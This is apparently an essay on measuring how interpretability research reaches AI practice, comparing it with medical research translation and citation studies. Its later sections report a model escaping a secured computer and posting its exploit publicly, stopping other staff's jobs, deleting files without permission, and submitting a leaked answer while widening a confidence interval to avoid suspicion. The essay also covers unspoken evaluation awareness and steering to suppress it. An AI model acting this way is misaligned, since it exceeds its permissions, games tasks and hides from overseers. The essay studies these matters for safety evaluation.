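Hanney and colleagues also recommend using "time lag" only for avoidable delays and "elapsed time" for the rest. Screening men for abdominal aortic aneurysms (swellings in the body's main artery) took 26 years to reach practice. Part of that time went to a large trial, which was necessary because screening sends some men for risky surgery on swellings that would never have burst. Cognitive behavioural therapy spread slowly partly because the health service had too few trained therapists, which was an avoidable delay. If an interpretability team spends a year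 checking whether its probe works on unfamiliar prompts, that year is elapsed time, but any further delay because no engineer has time to connect the probe is time lag.

### Tracing back from successes

Successes are easy to find, but working backwards from them to the research behind them has produced some of the most contradictory results in the study of research. In the 1960s the US Defense Department set up Project Hindsight to find out what it was getting for the money it spent on science. Teams of engineers and scientists took 20 weapon systems, such as the Polaris missile and the Mark 46 torpedo, and identified what was new in each compared with its predecessor. They traced each novelty back to "events", meaning a new idea and the first work to test it, and described 710 of them. They classed 91% as technology and 9% as science. Undirected science, which researchers do without an application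 in mind, accounted for 0.3%.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected science, commissioned its own study, TRACES. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the TRACES researchers studied civilian innovations and set no limit on how far back they looked. They classed about 70% of the events they found as "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge.

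The usual explanation for the difference is the time window. Hindsight's teams went back only to the end of the Second World War, about 20 years. In TRACES, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the events aimed at an application. A 20-year window therefore excludes a much larger share of the non-mission research.

But the window can't explain the whole difference. In a rough calculation, 100 TRACES events would include 70 non-mission events. Excluding events more than 20 years old would leave 21 of those 70, and between 19 and 30 of the other 30, depending on how many were late development work. The non-mission share would fall from 70% to between 41% and 53%, still far above 0.3%.

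The rest of the gap must come from other choices. Hindsight covered weapons, while TRACES covered civilian products. In TRACES, each technology's team classified its events independently and had a lot of discretion. Hindsight's figures weight every event equally, so the transistor counts for no more than an improvement to a torpedo. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine calls this criticism fair.

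The sponsors also had an interest in the answer. An early version of the Hindsight report concluded that the contribution of recent undirected research was "very small". After the National Science Foundation and another agency expressed concern, the department changed this to say that contributions were greatest when the research was "oriented". Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit Hindsight in advance. Most accounts of interpretability's usefulness also come from interested parties.

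The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering wrote in its final report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from the study about the long-term value of undirected research. It also acknowledged that the teams had studied only successes. It explained that failures are hard to define, and gave the example of the Navaho missile, which never entered service but produced much useful technology.

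The classic study tracing medical advances back to research is by Comroe and Dripps, who in 1976 took the top ten clinical advances in heart and lung medicine and identified the articles essential to them. They concluded that 62% of these articles came from basic research. Because there was no limit on the starting point, the traces could go back centuries. Morris and colleagues list a lag of 306 years for the electrocardiogram. Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the method for newborn care and concluded that the study, as reported, was not "repeatable, reliable or valid". Using their own method, based on citation databases, they estimated that between 2% and 21% of the research was basic, but they warned against reading too much into that figure too.

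Even with better methods, backward tracing would keep its main weakness. It can show what share of the research behind successes was basic, but a funder needs to know what share of basic research leads to success. If 62 of 100 key articles were basic, they could have come from a total of 100 basic articles or 100,000. The same problem applies to Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone could trace its use of steering back to a handful of papers, all of which would look like excellent investments, but the trace would omit every other steering paper that looked just as promising at the time and was never used.

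A sound measurement of uptake in AI would therefore look more like the study of 101 promises. The researcher would choose a set of findings before knowing which were adopted, for example every paper from certain conferences in 2023 that claims a use in safety. They might then measure the time from first publication to the first system card that reports the method on a production model. The results would include the papers that were never adopted. To measure whether findings changed decisions, the researcher would need a later end point and should expect fewer findings to reach it.

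### An example with invented data

Even in a well-defined set, recent findings pose a problem because they have had less time to be adopted than old ones. To use invented numbers, suppose researchers publish 200 findings, all in January of some year, and someone checks at the end of 2026 which ones a developer has adopted.

| Published | Findings | Adopted in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
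| 2023 | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 4 | not yet known |
| 2025 | 60 | 0 | 3 | not yet known | not yet known |
| 2026 | 80 | 0 | not yet known | not yet known | not yet known |

Developers have adopted 15 of the 200 findings, or 7.5%. The percentage is low partly because 80 of the findings are less than a year old, and no finding in the table reached practice in its first year. The faster a field grows, the more its newest work lowers this percentage, even if each finding's chance of eventually being adopted stays the same.

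Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier method, which treats each year of age separately and uses only the cases they could observe throughout that year. If *n* of these findings are still waiting at the start of a year and developers adopt *d* of them during it, the share still waiting is multiplied by 1 − *d*/*n*.

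Developers adopt no findings in year 1. For year 2 there are 120 findings to observe, from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and developers adopt 6, which leaves 95% waiting. For year 3 there are 57 still waiting, 19 from 2023 and 38 from 2024. Developers adopt another 6, so the share waiting falls to 0.95 × 51/57, or 85%. For year 4 there are only 17 left to observe, and developers adopt 3, so the share falls to 0.85 × 14/17, or 70%. An estimated 30% of findings therefore reach practice within four years, four times the naive figure.

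The opposite mistake is to look only at the successes, which makes adoption seem faster than it is. The median adoption among the 15 adopted findings came in the third year, but 70% of all findings have still not been adopted after four years. The median of 24 years for famous treatments has the same bias because it includes only treatments that succeeded.

The method's last step rests on 17 findings, and the estimate would be 25% if developers had adopted two of them instead of three. The method also assumes that findings from 2026 will do as well at each age as those from 2023 did, which would be wrong if researchers picked the easy problems first. The curve doesn't cover year 5, and assuming that it keeps rising until then would be especially risky because the medical promises mostly succeeded early or not at all.

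### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Much of medicine's delay consists of steps that AI developers don't have to take. Morris and colleagues collected estimates that American drugs took about eight years to go from the start of clinical testing to approval, whereas interpretability probes don't need a license. A case described by Hicks and colleagues suggests how much approval requirements matter. A series of papers between 1995 and 2006 indicated that a blood protein called S100B could identify head-injury patients who didn't need a brain scan. By 2010 all the Scandinavian countries were using the test in their emergency departments, but the United States was not, because its regulator wanted stronger evidence that the test would improve care.

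Without a regulator, products can spread untested. Hicks and colleagues give the example of clinics that sell unproven stem-cell treatments. In AI too, quick uptake of a method would be weak evidence that it works. Uptake is also harder to measure without a licensing step, because licences and trial registrations leave dated public records, while an AI developer's internal decisions do not.

A second difference is that developers replace their models within months, while the human body was the same in 2002 as in 1979. A compound can still work decades after its discovery, but a direction that researchers found in one model's activations may not exist in the next model, so they have to look for it again. General methods, such as how to train a probe, should last longer than facts about a particular model. The survival estimate should count a finding as failed if it applies only to a model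 that nobody runs any more. Counting it as "still waiting" would make the field's prospects look better than they are.

The third and probably largest difference is that in medicine, the people who make a discovery and those who use it mostly work for different organisations. In the study of 101 promises, the strongest predictor of progress was whether industry had taken part from the start. When an author of the original paper worked in industry, the technology moved into human trials about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval 3 to 19). Companies may have joined the projects that already looked best, which would explain part of this effect. Ioannidis takes the result to mean that companies mostly develop research they have been involved in from the beginning and seldom pick up independent work.

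An organisation that controls every step from research to practice can move fast. In 2009 the US Army and Marines asked a panel of civilian experts for a way to protect soldiers from a second concussion. The panel wrote a protocol in 36 hours, and within six weeks the forces were screening everyone who had been close to an explosion in Iraq or Afghanistan. In late 2014 a group of volunteers began trying to introduce similar screening in American emergency departments and found it much harder, although the evidence already existed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have in-house interpretability teams, resemble the military in having this control.

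The meaning of low uptake therefore depends on where a finding came from. If a university group published a method three years ago and no developer has used it, that is weak evidence about the method's value, because in medicine independent research often takes much longer to reach practice, and most of it never does. A method invented by a developer's own staff faces few of those obstacles. If they still don't use it after three years and several generations of models, they have probably found it unhelpful or too expensive. DeepMind's disappointment with SAEs is more informative for this reason.

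## What citations can show about practical use

Citations are the easiest evidence of uptake to collect. They are public and dated, and a citation index covers findings that led to nothing as well as famous ones. But a citation shows only that one document mentions another. How much it reveals about practice depends on who cited the work and why.

### The citation record from 2018 to 2023

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint that interpretability research has little influence on how people build language models in *From Insights to Actions*, the main citation study of the field so far. They began with 9,248 papers published between 2018 and 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two major natural language processing (NLP) conferences. They then added the papers that cite these or are cited by them, which gave a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

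Their subject was "interpretability and analysis", meaning any work that aims to better understand how NLP models behave or what happens inside them. This is much broader than mechanistic interpretability and would include, for example, a study that varied a model's prompts and compared its answers.

Both conferences sort papers into tracks by subject, and interpretability and analysis has had its own track since 2020. For papers from elsewhere, the researchers trained a classifier to guess the track from the title and abstract. Its F1 score was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (the share of papers the classifier puts in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of papers belonging there that it finds). The researchers mainly needed to tell interpretability papers from the rest, so they checked that separately. The classifier was right for 78.1% of 105 papers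 that their survey respondents had suggested and 87.8% of 556 papers that two of the researchers had labelled by hand.

Everything the classifier labelled as interpretability was correct, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers in the set. Mosbach and colleagues say that this makes their positive results conservative. However, it inflates one of them, the finding that most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the subfield. When an interpretability paper that the classifier missed cites its own field, that citation is counted as coming from outside. The finding still held when they repeated the count using only conference papers with official labels. Of 2,283 citations to interpretability papers, 846 (37.1%) came from inside the subfield, which was about average among the tracks.

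The study compared tracks using the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 5 and 40 citations, and three translation papers have 3, 4 and 10. The interpretability paper has more citations in five of the nine possible pairings, so the index is 56%. If the 40 were 4,000, the index would still be 56%, but the average for interpretability would be far higher. In the actual data for 2023, the index for interpretability against machine translation was 57.1%, and only the tracks on ethics and large language models did better.

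They also measured betweenness centrality, which is the share of the shortest citation chains between pairs of papers that pass through a given paper. Papers that link otherwise separate parts of a field score highly. The median interpretability paper scored 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, the second-highest median of any track after large language models, at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷.

These results show that NLP researchers read and cite interpretability work. But both measures compare papers with other papers, so a subfield could score highest on both even if no developer ever used its findings.

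### Which citations record influence

Mosbach and colleagues came closer to measuring practical use by examining papers that seemed to depend heavily on interpretability work. They took the ten most cited interpretability papers and found 456 papers outside the subfield that the search engine Semantic Scholar marks as "highly influenced" by at least one of them. Over a third of these papers proposed new methods, which is good evidence against the claim that interpretability never leads to better models.

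However, their examples are mostly about behaviour. Some papers introduce methods that improve how a model learns from examples in its prompt, and cite an analysis of such examples. Others introduce methods that reduce bias, and cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. Using the analysis or the datasets doesn't require reading a model's activations. In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2025) used a language model to characterise thousands of papers from several research fields, and found that researchers outside NLP rarely use explanations of a model's internal components.

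Some of the 456 may actually be interpretability papers. The researchers labelled these 456 by hand, along with the 50 most cited interpretability papers and the 50 most cited other papers. The classifier made 68 errors on these 556 papers. It had no false positives, so all 68 must have been interpretability papers it missed, and most of them were probably among the 456.

Mosbach and colleagues also checked whether interpretability work had influenced the 50 most cited papers outside the field, which mostly introduced popular models, methods and datasets. According to Semantic Scholar, it had strongly influenced 22 of them. The team concludes that the most influential NLP research acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them. Researchers tended to cite the leading interpretability papers for background and the leading papers on other subjects mostly for their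 methods.

All of these counts rely on Semantic Scholar's label. Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) developed the method behind it in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*. They had an expert classify 465 citations between NLP papers, and the citing paper used or extended the earlier work in only 14.6% of cases. They then trained a classifier on clues such as how often a paper cites the earlier work and in which sections. When they set it to catch 90% of the citations where the paper used or extended the earlier work, 65% of the citations it flagged were of that kind. If Semantic Scholar's current label is about as accurate, roughly 160 of the 456 papers neither used nor extended the interpretability paper that supposedly influenced them.

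A paper's authors should know better than outside readers what influenced it. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 researchers from many fields about 17,154 references in their own papers. The researchers said 54% of the references had little or no influence on their choices. The lowest rating meant the paper would have been very similar without the reference, which is close to asking about the reference's counterfactual effect.

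References to highly cited papers were more likely to reflect a major influence. The chance was 6.2% for a reference to a paper with one citation and 20.6% for a reference to a paper with 10,000. Raw counts may therefore understate the influence of famous papers relative to obscure ones. Even so, about four in five citations to the most famous papers don't reflect a major influence, and these figures cover only influence on other research, not on developers' decisions.

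### Measures that end at the clinic

Medical researchers have tried to trace citations from laboratory work to research on humans. Weber used the US National Library of Medicine's subject headings to sort about 20 million articles by whether they concerned animals, cells and molecules, or humans. These three categories are the corners of Weber's "triangle of biomedicine". An article about both cells and animals sits halfway along the edge between those two corners, and a field sits at the average position of its articles. A field's position can change over time, as it did for research on brown fat, which was mostly about animals until the late 1990s and shifted towards the human corner after scientists found that adult humans have brown fat too.

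Weber then followed chains of citations. If a trial cites a mouse study that cites a paper about a protein, the protein paper is two steps from human research. A group's translational fraction is the share of its articles from which some chain leads to an article about humans alone. Its translational distance is the average number of steps in the shortest such chain, counting only articles that have one. For articles about cells and molecules, the fraction was 37.9% and the distance was 3.08 steps, which took 8.7 years on average. Only 10% of all citations crossed between opposite sides of the triangle, so most knowledge seems to pass through intermediate research before reaching the human corner.

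Articles about humans had a translational fraction of 19.2%, half that of articles about cells, even though the fraction is meant to measure progress toward research on humans. Weber's citation data came from an archive that holds only a small part of the literature, and 77.5% of the human articles had no citations there. A low translational fraction can therefore mean that a field is rarely cited or that the database is incomplete, rather than that the field's findings are far from practice.

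An article about humans also doesn't show that treatment changed. Weber acknowledges this, treats the times as lower bounds, and suggests giving trials and guidelines their own corner. Hutchins, Davis and colleagues (2019) used this stricter end point in *Predicting translational progress in biomedical research*. They followed every research article from 1995 for 20 years and found that 25% had been cited by a clinical trial or guideline.

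Citation counts were a poor guide to which papers would receive a clinical citation. Papers with between 30 and 100 citations had roughly an even chance of receiving one, while 14.9% of papers with just eight citations did. So Hutchins and colleagues trained a model on 22 features of each paper and of the papers that cited it. Using data from only the first two years after publication, the model predicted with 84% accuracy whether a paper would ever receive a clinical citation. Always predicting "no" would have been right at least three times out of four, but would have had an F1 score of zero, compared with the model's 0.56. The most useful features were how quickly a paper gathered citations and what the papers citing it were about. The subject of the paper itself mattered less.

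The authors call clinical citations "shots on goal" because many trials do not succeed. The measure can also miss important work. When the authors checked the papers behind the Nobel Prizes in medicine from 1995 to 2018, clinical articles had cited all but four, which were 1984 papers on circadian rhythms, the body's daily cycles.

Other researchers start from guidelines and look at what they cite. Lewison and Sullivan (2008), in *The impact of cancer research*, examined 43 British cancer guidelines and found that they cited British papers nearly three times as often as expected from Britain's share of cancer research. British studies may suit British patients better, or guideline writers may know their colleagues' work best. A developer's documents could favour its own research for the same reasons.

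Missing references are a more basic problem. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* reports that only 22 of 31 British cancer guidelines could be analysed. Five had no reference list, one cited only policy and practice documents, and the software couldn't read the references in the other three. Even when a guideline cites a paper, the citation shows only an intermediate step, as *Assessing research impact in academic clinical medicine* points out.

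Tracing from patents works the same way, because patents list earlier inventions and papers. Patent examiners add some of these references, so the inventor may never have read a cited paper. Patents would probably be less useful than guidelines for studying AI safety, since developers can run a probe without patenting it.

For government policy, the nearest equivalent is Overton, a searchable index launched in 2019 that uses text mining to detect references in policy documents. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) notes that these references show attention from policymakers, "or at least from authors of policy documents". The same caution applies to any document a company publishes about its models.

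### System cards as the end point

In AI, system cards and safety frameworks are the closest equivalents to clinical guidelines. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. To apply Weber's method here, a researcher would first choose a set of interpretability papers, like the 101 medical promises. The researcher would then collect the system cards and frameworks that the main developers published over the next three years, extract their references, and follow the citations back.

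To illustrate the calculation, suppose there are eight interpretability papers (A to H), three papers on other subjects (P, Q and R) and one system card.

| Document | What it cites |
|---|---|
| System card | A, P |
| P | B, C, Q |
| Q | D |
| R | E |
| E | F |

The card cites A directly, so A's distance is 1. B and C reach the card through P, so their distance is 2. D reaches it through Q and then P, so its distance is 3. E and F have citations, but none of the chains leads to the card, and nobody cites G or H. Four of the eight papers reach the card, so the translational fraction is 50%. The translational distance is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3) / 4, or 2.

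Weber also defined translational closeness, which is the average of 1 divided by the distance over all the papers, with zero for any paper that never arrives. Here it is (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 8, or 0.29.

Suppose the card mentions P only in a sentence of background. If the researcher doesn't count that citation, B, C and D lose their connection to the card. Or suppose P is a survey of the field that cites all eight papers. Finally, suppose the developer's staff used the method from H on the model and described the result in the card, but didn't cite the paper.

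| Version of the example | Fraction | Distance | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| Without the background citation to P | 12.5% | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| P is a survey that cites all eight papers | 100% | 1.9 | 0.56 |
| With the uncited use of H | 62.5% | 1.8 | 0.42 |

The developer did the same work in the first three versions, but the fraction ranges from 12.5% to 100%. Dropping the background citation also makes the distance look better, because the papers furthest from the card are no longer counted. Closeness correctly falls when the citation is dropped, so it is the safer summary.

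In a real study, researchers would have to read the citing passages as well as count them. For each passage in a system card that cites a paper or names a method, they would record whether the developer applied the method to the model, compared its results with the paper's, or only mentioned it. Direct citations that report a result would be evidence that someone had tried the method on a production model. Longer citation chains would show where ideas came from, though surveys should probably not count as links. The study would still not show whether the result changed anything.

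No published study appears to have traced AI safety papers into system cards in this way. The closest is *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which used release reports to choose important benchmarks to check for errors. It took the results tables from five reports, including those for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and kept the benchmarks that appeared in at least two. This required merging different names for the same test, such as "SWE-bench Verified" and "SWEBench-V". Anyone tracing interpretability methods would also have to merge different names for the same method.

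This approach rightly treats release documents as evidence of what developers rely on. But it starts from the benchmarks that developers chose, so it can't show what share of all benchmarks they ignore. It also mainly covers capability tests, and developers have much more reason to report a high score on a well-known test than to cite the paper behind a monitoring method.

Other studies of AI safety research cover only papers and code. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) measured the influence of papers about language model safety by their citations and GitHub stars, a kind of bookmark on the code-sharing site. It found that the papers had influenced more than four scientific fields on average, including some in the arts and materials science. This wide influence doesn't show that anyone made a model safer.

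According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), the odds of being among the most cited 1% are about 4.5 times as high for corporate papers as for academic ones, after controlling for subject. This may be because companies do better or more relevant research, or because their names attract attention. Either way, ranking papers by citations would favor company research without showing whether the companies use it.

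### Use that leaves no citation

A successful method can become so familiar that people stop citing its source. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, searched the full text of physics papers for mentions of well-known discoveries that did not cite the original work. The papers that introduced these discoveries had, on average, 0.98 of these "hidden citations" for every ordinary one. The 1981 paper on cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8. The researchers warn that figures for individual papers are provisional. They found the same pattern in computer science.

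The more people discussed a discovery, the less often they cited its source. Citation counts can therefore miss methods that have become routine. An engineer who mentions training a linear probe, for example, probably sees no need to cite the work that introduced the technique.

Following chains of citations solves part of this problem. For most of the topics that Meng and colleagues examined in detail, about 60% of the papers with a hidden citation cited something else that cited the original. Weber's method would still find these links but would overstate the distance by one step.

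Searching system cards for method names would find more than searching for citations, but it works only if a name clearly refers to one piece of research. In physics, "quantum discord" is specific enough, but "quantum mechanics" is too general. In interpretability, "sparse autoencoder" would probably work well enough. "Probe" wouldn't, because people use the word for many kinds of tests, and even a correct match wouldn't show which of many papers the team had learned from.

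Much interpretability work never appears in a journal or at a conference. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that, because they started from two NLP conferences, they may have missed influential work at machine learning conferences, on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and on company blogs such as Anthropic's. Their starting papers end in 2023, before the year DeepMind's team spent largely on SAEs. The study describes academic NLP in those years well, but it is a poor basis for judging the field in 2026.

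Work inside companies is even harder to count. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), researchers collected the safety papers of three leading developers. They acknowledged that they had missed any work that was unpublished or not written up as a paper. A company may keep a result secret because competitors could use it, or its staff may not want to write a paper. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion of the study described the state of the art in valuing labs' safety publications as "count the papers (and maybe elicit vibes from friends)".

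Even people who build tools for others to use can't always tell whether anyone uses them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of AI safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, and still didn't know whether other model developers had adopted it. Those who worked in industry said their own safety evaluations relied on internal methods, such as adversarial testing and user logs, instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews are too few to show how common these experiences are. But benchmarks should be easier to trace than most interpretability findings, since a developer that reports a score normally names the test.

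In-house research adds a timing problem. If Anthropic's interpretability team invents a method, uses it in an audit and publishes the paper six months later, the system card describing the audit can't cite the paper. A study that only followed citations forward from papers would count this as a failure to reach practice, although the method was in use before it was published. The researcher would need to match methods as well as papers, and measure time from the first documented use or the first publication, whichever came earlier.

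## Case studies of model audits and release decisions

A citation may show that a developer's staff knew about a paper, but not what they would have done without it. A case study can provide better evidence by examining whether one finding influenced one decision and what else the decision-makers knew. But anyone who already knows the decision can write an account in which the research led to it. People who study research impact have developed several ways to guard against this.

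### How a case study becomes evidence

Martin Buxton and Stephen Hanney devised the Payback Framework in the 1990s to assess what health research achieved. They listed five kinds of benefit: new knowledge, help for future research, better-informed policies and products, better health or health care, and wider economic gains. They also mapped the steps that lead to these benefits: choosing a topic, funding, research, publication, a guideline or product, adoption, and final outcomes. An assessor interviews the researchers and the supposed users, collects documents, and tries to establish what happened at each step.

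Tracing each step from a paper to its effect in practice shows where evidence is missing. If a team published a medical paper and patients later did better, but an assessor can't find a guideline that used the paper or a doctor who had heard of it, the case that the paper helped is weak. In AI, a paper on steering and a system card that reports a steering test are evidence for the early steps. They don't show adoption, because a developer can run a test and ignore the result.

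Britain has used case studies on a much larger scale. The national Research Excellence Framework (REF) grades university research and guides the allocation of public money. In 2014 it counted impact outside academia for the first time, and universities submitted almost 7,000 case studies of about four pages each. Panels graded them on reach (how widely the effects spread) and significance (how much difference they made). A university had to show that its research had made a "distinct and material contribution" to the effect, but not that the research was necessary for the effect, which is much harder to establish.

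The grades seem to have depended partly on how the case studies were written. *Writing impact case studies* (Reichard, Reed and colleagues, 2020) compared high-scoring and low-scoring examples from 2014. The high-scoring ones usually specified who had benefited and gave evidence of how much, while the low-scoring ones tended to describe activities that were supposed to lead to a benefit. Research with a large but poorly documented effect could therefore score below research with a smaller, well-documented one. Universities also chose which cases to submit, so the collection has the same weakness as tracing back from successful treatments. Both problems also apply to system cards, where a developer chooses which of its own tests to describe.

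Process tracing, a method from political science, deals more directly with causes. The investigator asks what records would exist if the claimed cause were real, and how likely those records would be if it weren't. Stephen Van Evera named the main tests. In a "hoop" test, the investigator looks for evidence that must exist if the claim is true, so failing to find it is very damaging to the claim. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, though its absence proves little.

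The imagined developer delayed a launch by two weeks after a high probe score. Suppose an investigator starts out 25% confident that the score caused the delay. The chances below are invented.

| Record | Chance it exists if the score caused the delay | Chance it exists if not | Confidence if found | Confidence if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is dated before the decision (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 39% | 3% |
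| Minutes of a meeting give the score as the reason (smoking gun) | 30% | 2% | 83% | 19% |

Confidence of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. An investigator is 15 times as likely to find the minutes if the claim is true (30% against 2%), so finding them raises the odds to 15 to 3, or 83%. If the investigator can't find them, confidence falls only to 19%. White-box results in system cards nearly always pass the hoop test, because developers run most of their tests before release. Smoking guns are rare in published documents, so a developer's silence about why it acted is only weak evidence that interpretability played no part.

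### The steering test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 is the most frequently cited case. In about 13% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audit, the model wrote that it might be in a test, which made its good behaviour hard to interpret. Researchers suppressed the internal directions associated with that suspicion and reran the tests. Misbehaviour rose somewhat, and Anthropic released the model.

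This was clearly a trial on a production model. It is harder to tell whether it changed the release decision, because the result was mostly reassuring. A reassuring result changes the decision only if the developer would otherwise have delayed the launch, restricted access or kept testing.

The clearest decision to follow from the audit was made at another company, DeepMind, whose interpretability team changed direction. In the talk explaining the change, Nanda presented the audit first among the case studies that had influenced the team's thinking about how to do interpretability. This is unusually good evidence because it comes from someone who made the decision. However, the decision was about what researchers should work on, so it affected the safety of any model only indirectly.

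### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, includes a much larger white-box audit, with about 30 pages on the model's internals. The researchers used SAEs, steering and an "activation verbalizer", a model trained to turn an activation into a short English description. Its descriptions can include false details, so the researchers treated a concept as present only when it kept recurring.

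The researchers used the verbalizer to look for suspicions of testing that the model didn't voice. In the automated audit, another AI plays the user and sets up situations that might tempt the model to misbehave. The verbalizer was applied at the start of each of the model's turns, and an AI grader looked for descriptions such as "simulated AI safety evaluation". Anthropic's main result is that in about 29% of transcripts, the model considered that it might be in a test without saying so.

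This figure depends on the unit counted. Only 7.6% of individual turns showed awareness of testing, spoken or not, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of conversations and in most full investigations, which can each contain several conversations, although some of these investigations ended with an open discussion of the test. To check for false alarms, the researchers applied the same method to 465 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic. They found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, so the tool does not flag awareness indiscriminately. But ordinary coding is less dramatic than the audit's scenarios, and false alarms might be more common in real work with higher stakes.

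Anthropic judged the 29% figure "low enough", together with its other evidence, to believe that it understood the model's behaviour in unusual situations reasonably well. It had not applied this method to any earlier model, so it had no earlier figure for comparison. It also gave no threshold, so it might have reached the same conclusion at 40%.

In the steering test, researchers suppressed three directions related to testing and monitoring in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mostly through more cooperation with human misuse. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. Anthropic had already released both of those models, so the result is relevant to whether the new one was comparatively safe.

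A version of this test also informed a formal decision about wider internal use. Anthropic was so worried about the model's abilities that, for the first time, it withheld an early version from the tools that let a model act inside the company's systems. Over 24 hours, staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments, including an automated audit that used steering to suppress the model's evaluation awareness. They combined their findings into one recommendation, research leaders reviewed it, and wider internal use began on February 24.

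This is probably the best-documented use of interpretability in a decision about a model. There was an identifiable decision, and the people with authority to make it had the results in time and could have said no. It would probably meet the REF's standard of a material contribution, but it is less clear that it would meet the counterfactual standard. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Anthropic did not report what the steered audit contributed to this conclusion, so leaders might have decided the same thing without it.

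The check also missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered only by monitoring internal use after the window had closed. In one later episode, a simulated user asked the model to escape from a secured computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its exploit, unprompted, on several obscure public websites. In another, a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone else's as well.

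Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The automated auditor struggles to imitate very long working sessions, many of the worst behaviours are rare, and a 24-hour deadline encouraged staff to concentrate on blatant problems. Steering could not have fixed any of these, because although it can make a model less suspicious of a test, it can't add several hours of realistic work to the test. Anthropic still considered the check worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, which would make steering part of a routine process.

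### Explaining what the model had done

Researchers then examined the model's activations during some of these episodes. In one, the model had been told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task, but an overly broad search it wrote returned the answer anyway. The model submitted the leaked value and widened its confidence interval so that the answer would look, in its own words, "tight but not implausibly tight".

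Much of this was visible in the written reasoning, but the activations added evidence about intent. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests it found the answer by accident. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, followed by features associated with avoiding suspicion as the model adjusted the interval. Anthropic concluded from such cases that early versions knew they were being deceptive, even when what they wrote left this unclear.

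Other experiments produced unexpected results. Steering the model towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" often made the model refuse to continue, apparently because the feature represented both the risky action and a sense that it was wrong. These results might lead someone to reconsider a plan to make a model safer by keeping it calm, which would be conceptual use.

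These findings are harder to connect to a change in the model. Anthropic adjusted training at several points with the bad behaviours in mind, but it doesn't say that these particular studies prompted any of the adjustments. It does report that it sometimes fixed training problems it had found through routine monitoring of activations during training. When the researchers tried to explain how training had altered the behaviours, they struggled to attribute the changes to particular internal representations. In some cases they had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands, which doesn't require interpretability.

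### From Claude Fable 5 to 5.2

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair compares three measures of evaluation awareness. The first is how many of 300 tokens (short pieces of text) sampled from each transcript had verbalized activations that mentioned a test. The second combines the scores of three probes. The third is the model's answer when asked, after each conversation, how likely it was that the conversation had been a test.

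All three measures distinguished tests from real work and were higher for scenarios that looked more suspicious, but they agreed only weakly. They disagreed most on scenarios based on real coding sessions, where the probes found about as much awareness as in real work, while the other two measures found much more. An auditor who used only the probes could have concluded that realistic scenarios had largely solved the problem.

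The steering results were also less clear than before. The researchers used 200 scenarios, chosen to include many where the model tended to mention being tested. Of the three directions they suppressed, only one clearly reduced such remarks and increased misbehaviour. They also suppressed control directions unrelated to safety, such as the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These had "comparable or smaller" effects on misbehaviour, so some of the increase may have come from disturbing the model's activations in any direction.

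A series of system cards with steering tests is, in a sense, good evidence of a routine process. But the June test used a tenth of the April test's steering strength and a different set of scenarios, so readers can't compare the results to find a trend as they could with a standard laboratory measurement.

Anthropic was still "fairly confident" that it could test the model for major alignment problems, and it gave four reasons. For some of the most worrying scenarios, it had realistic data from internal use. Earlier models had behaved in deployment much as pre-release tests suggested they would. When researchers used white-box methods to interfere with the model's reasoning about tests, its behaviour generally changed little. More speculatively, real high-stakes situations might look as strange to a model as simulated ones.

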